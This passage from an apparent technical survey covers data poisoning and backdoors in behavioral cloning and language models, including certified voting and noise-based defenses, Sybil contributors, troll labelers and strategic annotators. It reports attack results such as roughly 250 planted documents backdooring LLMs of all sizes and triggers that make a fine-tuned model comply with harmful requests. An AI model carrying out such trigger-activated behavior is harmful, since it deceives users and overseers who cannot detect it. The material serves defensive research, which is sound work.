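In *SilentDrift* (2026), the adversary can only add demonstrations and has no access to the model. The poisoned share is 2%, or one episode per task. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% on five manipulation tasks with 10% of the data poisoned. Larger shares began to harm ordinary performance, which would make the poisoning easier to notice. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisons only 1% and aims to make the robot carry out a different task from the one in the instruction. For each model and group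 of tasks, it compares 500 episodes with the signal to 500 without it, from the same starting positions.

These percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things. *SilentDrift* measures how much of the ordinary success rate the signal removes, so a fall from 90% to 9% counts as 90% attack success. Kalra and colleagues count how often the policy takes one particular action, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* checks whether the robot puts a specific object in a specific place. *AttackVLA* (2025) offers a common benchmark. For people collecting demonstrations, the number of poisoned episodes may matter more than their share of the data, since one bad episode among about fifty can easily slip through a manual review.

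### Why a small average error is no protection

The guarantees for robust losses concern averages over the states that the expert visits. Suppose the signal is present at a share q of those states. Let e₀ be the policy's error rate without the signal and e₁ its error rate with it. The average error is then

(1 − q) · e₀ + q · e₁.

A theorem that limits this average to B guarantees only that e₁ ≤ B/q. With B = 1% and a signal that occurs once in 10,000 steps, the limit on e₁ is 100, which is useless because e₁ cannot exceed 1. If the signal never occurs in clean demonstrations, q is zero, and a policy that errs whenever it sees the signal can have an average error of zero. The bounds on lost reward don't limit these errors either, because they compare the two policies in an environment where nobody shows the signal.

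Training on clean data does not guarantee how a policy will behave on images unlike any the expert saw. In the driving experiment, though, the adversary chose how the poisoned policy would respond to the signal, while the clean policy's response was accidental.

Correct labels also remove the clue that most filters rely on, which is poor fit. Suppose a policy gives acceleration a probability of 90% on a certain stretch of road, for a log-loss of 0.11. If the signal is present and the policy has learned the association, the probability might be 99.9% and the loss 0.001. The altered records then fit better than the clean ones, so trimming keeps them and likelihood weighting gives them more influence. RBC would not help either, because at a corruption rate of 2.31%, about 72% of its batches of 14 records contain no altered record. A clean policy and a backdoored one that agree without the signal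 would therefore tie, as in the red-light example.

A verified set could do better, because if none of its images contains the signal, a discriminator may learn to treat records with the signal as suspect. The discriminator would have to detect the signal, which might be small or look like ordinary variation. Pandian and Baheri did not test their weights on backdoors, so whether this works is unknown.

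A learner cannot ignore rare cues either, because some are legitimate, as the skid recoveries were. One example is a temporary road sign that appears in only fifty recordings.

### Letting separately trained policies vote

A certificate for a single decision avoids the average. It gives a number of changes to the training data that cannot alter the policy's action on one particular input. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such certificates for image classifiers. The same procedure works for policies with a finite list of actions:

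1. Assign each training record to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself.
2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or removing one record changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. A switched vote narrows the lead by two. The number of changes that the vote is certain to survive is thus

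(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

Suppose we divide 10,000 driving trajectories into 50 parts of about 200 each, and the 50 policies vote 38 to 12 for braking at a certain red light. Switching 13 votes would produce a 25-25 tie. The decision therefore stays the same after up to 13 trajectories are added or removed (0.13% of the dataset) if ties go to braking, or up to 12 (0.12%) if ties go to accelerating. Replacing a trajectory counts as one removal and one addition, which can affect different parts, so the decision is guaranteed to stay the same for only up to six replacements (0.06%).

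The theorem holds for any distribution of clean data and however the planted records look. The owner can apply it without having the clean dataset. If the policies trained on the received data vote 38 to 12, then every dataset within 12 changes of it leads to the same action, including the clean one if the adversary made at most 12 changes.

Certificates of this kind also cover backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the signal alone would not mislead models trained on clean data. The owner does not need to know the signal in advance, because the policies vote on the image that the car receives. The certificate guarantees only that the poisoning has not changed the action, so if the clean policies would have accelerated at the red light, the car still will.

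### What counts as one change

How trajectories are assigned to parts determines what the certificate counts. If the adversary can overwrite trajectories but cannot move them or add new ones, the owner can assign them by their position in storage. Each replacement then affects only one part, and the decision survives 12 replacements instead of six. If the owner keeps all of a contributor's trajectories in the same part, the decision survives 12 dishonest contributors, however many trajectories each one supplied.

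Edits to individual images are much harder to certify against. If an adversary scatters altered images at random over 2.31% of the steps in trajectories of 100 steps, about 90% of the trajectories contain at least one, so a certificate that tolerates corruption in 0.13% of trajectories is no help. Assigning each of the million state-action pairs to a part separately does not help either. The adversary has edited 23,100 pairs, and surviving that many switched votes requires a lead of at least 46,200. Even if the votes were unanimous, this would require 46,200 parts with about 22 pairs each.

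### The cost of small training sets

The lead cannot exceed k, so no certificate can exceed k/2 changes. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each model with less data to learn from. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many images can be added or removed while half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

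| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
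| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the easy task, the vote makes up for weak models, and the certificate covers corruption of up to 0.85% of the data. On CIFAR-10 it covers only 0.018%, and splitting the data into more parts lowers this figure because the models' predictions no longer agree. If the adversary can change only the labels, every model can learn visual features from all the images, which raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts to 90.9%. That variant requires trustworthy images, so it can't defend against the backdoor in the driving game.

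*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) guarantees predictions against more poisoned records by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean records to get an answer right, no method can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned records among N. If this is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible, given a sufficiently data-efficient learner. A driving decision that takes 200 trajectories to learn could then survive on the order of 50 poisoned trajectories among 10,000.

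Robot demonstrations are difficult to protect this way. With about fifty episodes per task, as in *SilentDrift*, splitting the data into 50 parts leaves each policy about one demonstration of each task. Robot movements are also continuous, so two policies seldom output exactly the same action. The owner could instead take the median of the 50 outputs for each joint. If 12 parts were poisoned, the median could then fall no lower than the 13th and rise no higher than the 38th of the sorted values that the 50 policies would have output without poisoning.

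### Certificates over a whole trajectory

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to sequences of decisions. It was designed for offline reinforcement learning, but its certificate for a single action requires only that each policy depends on its own part of the trajectories, so the certificate applies to behavioral cloning without change.

The tests used the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and a highway simulator. The table shows results for 50 parts with a basic learning algorithm and a separate vote at each step.

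| Task | Average number of changes tolerated per step | Return of one policy trained on all data | Return of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The loss on Breakout is uncertain because the single policy's return varied greatly between runs. Even at the best-protected steps, the certificates covered changes to only about 0.02% of Freeway's 121,892 trajectories and 0.01% of Breakout's 209,049.

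Averaging the tolerance over steps also hides the weakest step. The vote is certain to take the same actions throughout an episode only if the number of poisoned trajectories is within the smallest tolerance of any step. Suppose the policies vote 50 to 0 at 99 steps and 27 to 23 at the remaining one, with ties going to the original winner. The average tolerance is 24.8, but three added trajectories could change the episode. Wu and colleagues call states where the policies disagree bottleneck states. In Breakout, one occurs when the ball approaches the paddle, which is also when a wrong move does the most harm.

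Counting votes over several recent steps can help at a bottleneck. In an example by Wu and colleagues, six policies split 3 to 3 in the current state, so the decision tolerates no changes. Over the last seven states the count is 36 to 6, and the decision tolerates two changes. This works when the right action seldom changes from one step to the next, as in Freeway, where the player mostly walks forward. But with a window of four steps, the return fell from 60 to 15 on Breakout and from 29 to 13 on Highway.

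When some steps are not certified, Wu and colleagues compute a lower bound on the return. At each step they find all the actions that the assumed number of poisoned trajectories could produce, follow each one in the simulator, and take the lowest return. Twenty steps with two possible actions each can lead to a million episodes. Wu and colleagues therefore limited episodes to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, although full games can last tens of thousands. Unlike the certificates for single actions, these bounds require a simulator and known rewards. The method also requires a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state.

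A car could also use the vote as an alarm, and slow down or hand over control when the lead is too small. False alarms would be frequent on tasks like Breakout, where the average step tolerates only two changes. Running all the policies also takes longer than running one. With a variable voting window, episodes of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 in Breakout, compared with two to three seconds for a single policy.

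### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the vote with differential privacy, a technique originally designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. They add random noise during training, so that a limited number of changed records can only slightly alter the probability of any particular outcome. If an outcome has probability p when the data are clean, poisoning can raise it to at most

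e^λ · p + δ,

where λ and δ depend on the amount of noise and the number of changed records. The method works with continuous actions and random environments, and it can count either trajectories or single steps. The second option suits scattered edits like those in the driving game. In their experiments, the certified return stayed above half of its clean value with up to 7% of the data poisoned. They put the corresponding figure for COPA at 0.008%.

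Keeping half the return is a weak guarantee for a car, but the inequality also limits the probability of an accident, including while the signal is present. If e^λ is 2 and δ is negligible, an accident probability of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.2%. The 0.1% must be the probability for policies trained on clean data with the noisy method, which usually performs worse than ordinary training. Both probabilities are also averages over the random noise in training, so a risk of 0.2% could mean that every trained policy crashes once in 500 trips, or that one training run in 500 produces a policy that always crashes.

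## Deliberately falsified human behavioral data

Knowing how many poisoned trajectories a policy can tolerate is of little use without knowing how many one person can supply. Developers collect much of their behavioral data from people they have never met. Volunteers steer robot arms through a web page, drivers send in logs from their cars, and chatbot users provide conversations and ratings. Companies also pay contractors to write example answers for language models, and fine-tuning on those answers is behavioral cloning on text.

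### How falsifiers differ from careless people

Noise models treat errors as independent. If three crowdworkers label a message and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if one person controls two of the three accounts and always submits the wrong label, the majority is wrong every time.

The models also assume that contributors are trying to do the task well. A falsifier can drive perfectly on 99% of the road and do the wrong thing every time at one junction. Unlike Boltzmann errors, these errors occur where they do the most harm, as if β were positive on ordinary roads and negative at the junction. A learner that fits a single β to the whole log will infer that the driver is reliable and treat the wrong action at the junction as correct.

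Finally, a noise rate per record doesn't account for how many records each person sends. Most volunteers send a few, but someone with an agenda or a script that generates recordings may send a great many.

### Counting people instead of records

Suppose 10,000 people contribute driving recordings and 1% of them are malicious. Each honest person sends 10 recordings and each malicious one sends 200. The malicious share of the data is then

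(100 × 200) / (9,900 × 10 + 100 × 200) = 20,000/119,000 = 16.8%.

If the collector keeps at most ten recordings per person, the malicious share falls back to 1%. A looser cap of three times the usual volume still limits it to 2.9%. The learner can also keep every recording and limit each person's total weight in the loss.

However, a cap limits the malicious share of the whole dataset, not the share in each situation. If only 50 honest contributors recorded a recovery from a skid, and each of the 100 malicious contributors sends a false one, two thirds of the skid recoveries are false even though everyone is within the cap. This applies the concentration argument of Zhang and colleagues to people.

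Robust methods can also treat each contributor as the unit. If 20,000 of 119,000 recordings are bad, median-of-means needs more than 40,000 batches to keep most batches clean, so each batch holds only two recordings. The median can then be unaffected by any situation that appears in less than 29% of the data. If the learner instead puts all of a person's recordings in the same batch, 100 malicious people can spoil at most 100 batches, so 201 batches of about 50 people each are enough. The median can then be unaffected only by situations that fewer than 1.4% of people record. Voting by contributor works similarly and tolerates 12 dishonest people in the earlier red-light example.

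All of this assumes that each account belongs to a different person. If the 100 malicious people open 20 accounts each and send ten recordings from each account, every account stays within the cap, but the malicious share is 16.8% again. Median-of-means would need more than 4,000 batches, which leaves two accounts per batch. One person with 14 accounts could overturn the vote at the red light if each account ended up in a different part of the data.

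In a Sybil attack, one person contributes through many accounts. The recordings alone may not reveal it, because 20 accounts run by one careful person can look just like 20 people. Requiring a registered vehicle or a supervised first session helps by making accounts more expensive to create. If each account costs $5 to set up, an attacker would have to spend about $50,000 to match 9,900 honest contributors. That might deter a prankster, but a competitor might still pay it.

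### Trolls in chatbot data

The best-known case of users corrupting a system that learned from them is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Tay picked up language from its conversations, and in less than a day it was posting racist and sexist messages (CNN, 2016). According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. But users had also found that Tay would post anything they told it to repeat, so part of its output was copied on command rather than learned. Tay is therefore better evidence of how fast a group of users can find a weakness than of how false training data affect a model.

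In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones. The messages were real, but the researchers simulated the users who labeled them. Half the users were helpers, who always gave the right label, and the rest were trolls, who gave the wrong one 80% of the time. Each user labeled about ten messages, and the training set had only 200 messages.

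The defenses train a model on part of the data and compare its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. One defense removes every example where the prediction and label differ. Another removes all data from users whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A third removes those users' data and then the mismatched examples from the remaining users. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test data.

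| Defense | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove users and examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that considering a user's whole record helps, but removing whole users worked less well than removing individual examples, because the trolls labeled a fifth of their messages correctly and the dataset was so small that those labels were worth keeping. Combining user-level and example-level information worked best against ordinary trolls.

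A user's whole record separates trolls from helpers more reliably than a single label does. Suppose the first model is wrong on 30% of messages. Its labels then differ from 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of a troll's, so one mismatch is weak evidence of trolling. If we reject everyone with at least five mismatches in ten messages, we catch 87% of the trolls but also lose 15% of the helpers. With 100 messages per person and a threshold of 46 mismatches, we miss fewer than 0.1% of the trolls and lose fewer than 0.1% of the helpers, provided the model's errors are independent.

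The "gaslight" trolls sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize, and marked them all as safe. Every defense that removed data produced a worse classifier than using no defense. One likely reason is that the first model also misclassifies such messages as safe, so its predictions match the false labels. It is harder to explain why removing users gave the highest error, since every example removed that way in this test came from a troll.

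Ju and colleagues also examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had opened to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On a labeled sample of 527 messages, combining each message's score with the user's average identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message separately. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the filtered data, so the experiment tested only detection.

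Users can do harm even if they only rate answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious user feedback can plant false claims in a model later trained on it. Sincere feedback can also do harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real log in which a user got around a chatbot's safeguards and then praised the result. The praise was probably sincere, but a model trained to earn it would become less safe.

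### A near-constant number of documents

Pretraining a language model is also behavioral cloning, and almost anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. The documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, generally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

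The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

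Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contain. An attack can therefore be easy even when controlling a fixed share of the corpus would be impractical.

The guarantees for a corruption rate ε still hold, but this makes them less reassuring. In a large corpus, 250 documents are a fraction well below any ε that a robust method is likely to assume. As with backdoors in driving policies, a limit on the average error still allows failure after a rare phrase, so a smaller ε does not imply a weaker backdoor. If a filter removes 99% of planted documents, the attacker needs to plant about 25,000 instead of 250, however large the corpus is.

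The constant count of poisoned records was found in ordinary training, though, and does not apply to every learner. When separately trained models vote, the number of poisoned records they can tolerate may grow with the dataset.

Souly and colleagues note that they studied only simple behaviors and that more complex ones may require more poisoned data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

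*SilentCall* (2026) found that a backdoor in a tool-using model again depended on the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples rather than their share. The number needed was several times higher than 250, so 250 is not a general threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data, and that larger models were more susceptible. With the same share of poisoned text, the largest model tested carried out the planted behavior on about 10% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and more than 90% with another, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

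### Contributors who want a different policy

Some people falsify their demonstrations because they want the learned policy to suit them. A resident who contributes driving logs might always take a detour around her own street, even when it is inconvenient, so that self-driving cars learn to avoid it.

Whether demonstrators can gain by exaggerating their behavior depends on how the learner combines the contributions. Suppose five drivers prefer to follow the car ahead at a distance of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 seconds. If the learner takes the average, it gets 3 seconds, but the most cautious driver can raise this to the 7 they prefer by staying 27 seconds behind. If the learner takes the median, it gets 2 seconds whether or not that driver exaggerates, and none of the five can gain by exaggerating. However, the median doesn't reflect how much the cautious driver cares about keeping a longer distance.

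The same incentive exists in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the learner infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which contributors always gain by overstating the strength of their preferences, and always gain more by overstating it further, so no level of exaggeration is optimal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators have reason to behave strategically once they understand how the learner combines their answers.

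*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find a policy with the highest average reward across k people who each have their own reward function. In one example, a single strategic person makes an existing method's policy almost worthless by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or 1% with 100 people. The proof treats learning as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two options may be bad for everybody.

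Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie. It estimates each person's reward weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. This requires that a policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is often unrealistic. A car that drives faster usually also brakes harder. With d features and n comparisons per person, and ignoring constants and differences in coverage, the lost reward is at most about

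√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

With 25 features and 100 people, the first term is 0.5. Reducing the second term to 0.1 takes 25 million comparisons per person. The bound therefore guarantees that the method works with enough data, but not with a realistic amount.

Strategic contributors do not fit the usual corruption models well. The model used by Mandal and colleagues covers one person in a hundred lying about everything, but not all hundred exaggerating a little. However, people who will use the policy themselves have no reason to ruin it. If the data collector sees the same people repeatedly, it can also reward honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a rule that gives truthful workers more influence or payment over time.

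### Honest people who look like outliers

At some junctions in central Melbourne, drivers turn right from the far left lane to keep the tram tracks clear. In a dataset recorded mostly in other cities, this looks like a dangerous mistake. If 1% of contributors drive there, a learner designed so that no 1% of contributors can change its policy will not learn the maneuver. The data collector may be unable to tell these drivers from a group of saboteurs using the recordings alone, and so needs outside information, such as the local traffic rules.

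Judging people by their whole record can make this worse. Suppose the classifier in the troll calculation misreads a dialect and disagrees with 60% of the correct labels from people who use it. The filter rejects 83% of these people when it has ten messages from each, and more than 99% when it has 100, even though the extra data protects most helpers.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of harm in image classification. Defenses against poisoning also removed genuine examples from small groups, and in one case accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 55% to 41%. Methods that help small groups by giving more weight to examples that are difficult for the model also selected more than 98% of the poisoned examples, which in one case raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the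 conflict.

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) suggests looking at gradients, which show how each record would change the model, instead of losses. Records from a small group tend to pull the model in the same direction, while unrelated errors pull it in different directions. But one of the defenses Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested removes records with isolated gradients, and it still removed many records from small groups. Records from falsifiers who coordinate will also pull the model in the same direction, as those from a small group do.

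People who label data can disagree without anyone being wrong, and filtering them then affects whose views count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent answers may not express real preferences, which would justify some filtering. Still, choosing a quality threshold that changes nearly a fifth of the verdicts is not a purely technical decision.

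A median over contributors has a similar problem. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines evidence from several sources to check whether a model treats groups equally. It found that the median and the trimmed mean were biased even when every source was honest, because the sources differed so much.

### What a data collector can do

Contributor-level methods require a record of where each trajectory came from. The collector should store who supplied it, when, on which device, and who edited it afterwards. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the collector can delete everything that person sent. With 50 voting policies that each train on a separate part of the data, only one then needs retraining. A car can also sign its logs digitally, which shows that nobody changed them later but not that the driver behaved honestly.

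Caps have little downside and can be loose where honest recordings are plentiful. They do little to protect rare situations, as the skid example shows, so the collector should focus most of its verification effort there.

If someone falsifies a share f of their records, checking m of them at random finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m.

Two random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a troll who lies 80% of the time. It takes 59 checks to have a 95% chance of catching someone who falsifies 5% of their records. Random checks are very unlikely to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge corpus. If all documents were about the same length, a random sample of 10,000 from the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model would have less than a 2% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

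Collectors can check remote robot control data by replaying the commands in a simulator to see whether the object ends up in the right place. Ju and colleagues mixed a conversation with a known answer into their crowdworkers' assignments and discarded all the work of those who got it wrong. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that such tests are not feasible with anonymous users, and proposes estimating the quality of their answers and weighting the answers by that estimate. Unusual recordings need a reviewer who knows the local circumstances, because otherwise the Melbourne drivers' recordings will also fail the check.

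The collector can also hold back data from new accounts for some weeks before training on it. This leaves time to notice that many accounts opened on the same day and send similar recordings, and it delays the use of fake accounts. Tay's operators had no such delay. A patient adversary can still wait, and the policy learns about real changes later. This lag matters little for driving habits but more for a chatbot that has to keep up with the news.

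## Setting the assumed corruption rate and testing a robustness claim

Even with good records of who supplied what, a data collector rarely knows how much of a dataset is bad, but most robust methods need an assumed corruption rate ε before training starts. Median-of-means uses ε to set the batch size, and trimming uses it to decide how much data to drop. Anyone who relies on a published guarantee also has to judge whether the corruption in their data is within the guarantee's limit.

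### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose we train the median-of-means method RBC with batches of six, assuming that 5% of pairs are bad. If the true rate is 20% and the bad pairs are scattered through the data, only 26% of the batches (0.8⁶) are clean.

Random errors may then partly cancel, but the median can fail if all the bad records show the same wrong action. For example, policy A might give the correct action a probability of 99.9% and the wrong one 0.1%, while policy B matches the data at 80% and 20%. In a batch with one bad record, the average log-loss is 1.15 for A and 0.45 for B. B therefore fits better on the 74% of batches that contain a bad record, and RBC selects it. With batches of one, A would have fit better in 80% of the comparisons. Most batches of six are clean only if the true corruption rate is below about 11%, so assuming 5% leaves a safety factor of about two.

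Suppose we assume a corruption rate of 20% when the true rate is 1%. The batches shrink from 33 records to one, and situations that make up almost half of the data, instead of about 2%, can have no effect on the median. Batches of one also favor typical behavior over an expert's real variety. In the earlier example of an expert who turns left 80% of the time, a policy that turns left 99% of the time wins 80% of the single-record batches, whereas the expert's own policy wins 97% of clean batches of 33.

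Trimming has similar problems. If we drop 5% of the records when 20% are bad, at least about 16% of the remaining records are bad. If we drop 20% when 5% are bad, we discard clean records that make up at least 15% of the data.

Some estimators are less sensitive to the assumed rate. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption rate at 20% and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46%. Most mean estimators gave nearly the same error throughout, but one got worse when the assumed rate was too low. One of the insensitive methods uses the rate only to decide how many points to remove per round and stops when the data pass a check. A similar stopping rule for imitation learning would need a reliable sign that the remaining demonstrations are clean.

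### Can a learner do without ε?

Zhang and colleagues prove that in offline reinforcement learning, no learner can adapt to an unknown corruption rate ε unless the data cover all states and actions well. Their example is a single choice between two actions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records show the first action, always with a reward of 1, and the other 9,900 show the second, with an average reward of ½. If the data are clean, the first action is better. But if ε = 1%, the first action may always earn 0, and an adversary may have changed all 100 of its recorded rewards to 1.

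A learner that finds the best action on clean data has to choose the first action, and in the corrupted case it loses ½. A smaller ε does not reduce this loss, because the adversary can do the same to an even rarer action. The learner could choose the second action as a precaution if it knew that the data were corrupted, or try the first action a few times if it could interact with the environment.

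The argument does not carry over to imitation in this form. Suppose the same 100 records are the only ones from one junction, and all of them show the driver braking. Either the driver brakes there, or an adversary has overwritten every record. A learner that is accurate on clean data has to brake, and if that is wrong, it errs on 1% of the expert's steps. A learner that knows ε is 1% cannot tell the two cases apart either. At best it can choose at random, which halves the expected error in the worse case. Not knowing ε therefore doubles the worst-case expected error in this example. That error still shrinks with ε, because an imitator needs the rare action only as often as the expert does, whereas the best policy in the reinforcement learning example takes it all the time.

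Some methods don't use ε, including a majority vote in each state and the ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues applied to imitation learning. The ρ-estimator's error is proportional to the misfit in the data, however large that misfit is. It can therefore adapt to an unknown ε in principle when the contaminated trajectories meet its assumptions, though the computation is impractical for neural networks. Not knowing ε becomes a problem again if rare situations become common after deployment, as in the earlier example of emergencies, because a very small ε can then determine a large part of the outcome.

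*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general way to avoid choosing ε in ordinary estimation problems. The method runs the same estimator at several assumed rates β and keeps the smallest β whose estimate agrees with those at all larger assumed rates. It requires a known error bound f(β) that holds whenever β is at least the true rate. Two estimates agree if the distance between them is at most the sum of their bounds.

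Suppose we estimate one feature's average for IRL, with f(β) = √β to keep the numbers simple:

| Assumed rate β | Error bound f(β) | Estimate | Agrees with all larger rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.63 | 5.0 | yes |
| 20% | 0.45 | 5.1 | yes |
| 10% | 0.32 | 5.2 | yes |
| 5% | 0.22 | 5.9 | no |
| 2.5% | 0.16 | 6.3 | no |

The rule selects 5.2. The estimates at 5% and 10% differ by 0.7, which is more than the 0.54 sum of their bounds, so the two bounds cannot both hold. Every estimate that assumes a rate at or above the true one lies within its bound of the truth, so any two of these estimates differ by at most the sum of their bounds. From this, Jain and colleagues show that the selected estimate's error is at most three times the bound for the true rate, plus a small allowance for the gaps between the tested rates.

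The rule fails if a second quantity is unknown. Suppose a feature is 0 in 90% of the demonstrations and 21 in the rest. The data may be clean with a mean of 2.1, or the true value may always be 0, with 10% of the demonstrations corrupted. A limit on either ε or the standard deviation would distinguish these cases, but the data alone cannot. The filtering method for IRL can therefore use the rule only if the learner knows the standard deviation of clean feature totals. RBC cannot use the rule because it has no proven error bound to substitute for f.

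### Estimating the rate

The most direct way to estimate the corruption rate is to audit a random sample. If reviewers find 3 bad records among 200, the estimate is 1.5%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%. A cautious user would take the upper end, which gives RBC batches of seven. The 1.5% estimate would allow batches of 22, but if the true rate were 4.3%, only 38% of those batches would be clean. A larger audit that found 15 bad records in 1,000 would narrow the interval to between 0.8% and 2.5%.

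The sample must use the same unit as ε. Reviewing 200 random pairs estimates the share of bad pairs, but estimating the share of bad trajectories requires reviewing 200 whole trajectories. Reviewers may also miss errors, and the collector can measure how often by adding known false records to the sample. If reviewers catch only half of those records, the upper limit should double from 4.3% to roughly 8.6%. They may catch almost no poisoned images that have correct labels.

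An overall audit is also a poor guide to rare situations. If 50 of 10,000 recordings show a skid recovery, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, so reviewing all 50 is better.

Provenance can help limit the estimated corruption rate when reviewers might be fooled. Suppose 2% of the recordings passed through a server where anyone in the company could edit them. We can count all of these as corrupted. If an audit limits the rate among the others to 1%, the total is at most about 3%.

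Another option is to sweep ε, training at assumed rates of, say, 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and to compare the policies' actions on a fixed list of states that includes rare ones. We can't use the training loss to choose the rate, because trimming more of the worst-fitting records lowers it almost automatically. If the policy recovers from skids when we trim 0.2% but fails to when we trim 1%, we should review the recordings that the second run removed, since they may be either false or rare and valuable. Each rate needs several training runs so that we don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of ε. If the policy hardly changes over a wide range, the exact value matters little, though a backdoor could be present at every setting.

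### Comparing policies on corrupted held-out data

Practitioners usually choose between models by their loss on held-out data. If the held-out records come from the same source as the training records, they are corrupted at about the same rate, so a policy that has learned the errors looks good.

For example, suppose 5% of the held-out actions are the same wrong action. A policy that takes the correct action 99.9% of the time has an average log-loss of 0.35, while one that makes the error 5% of the time scores better, with a loss of 0.20. A larger held-out set only makes this result more certain. If a backdoor's trigger appears in the held-out images, the backdoored policy will also score better there. Splitting by contributor at least prevents one person's false habit from appearing in both the training and held-out sets, where it would look like successful generalization.

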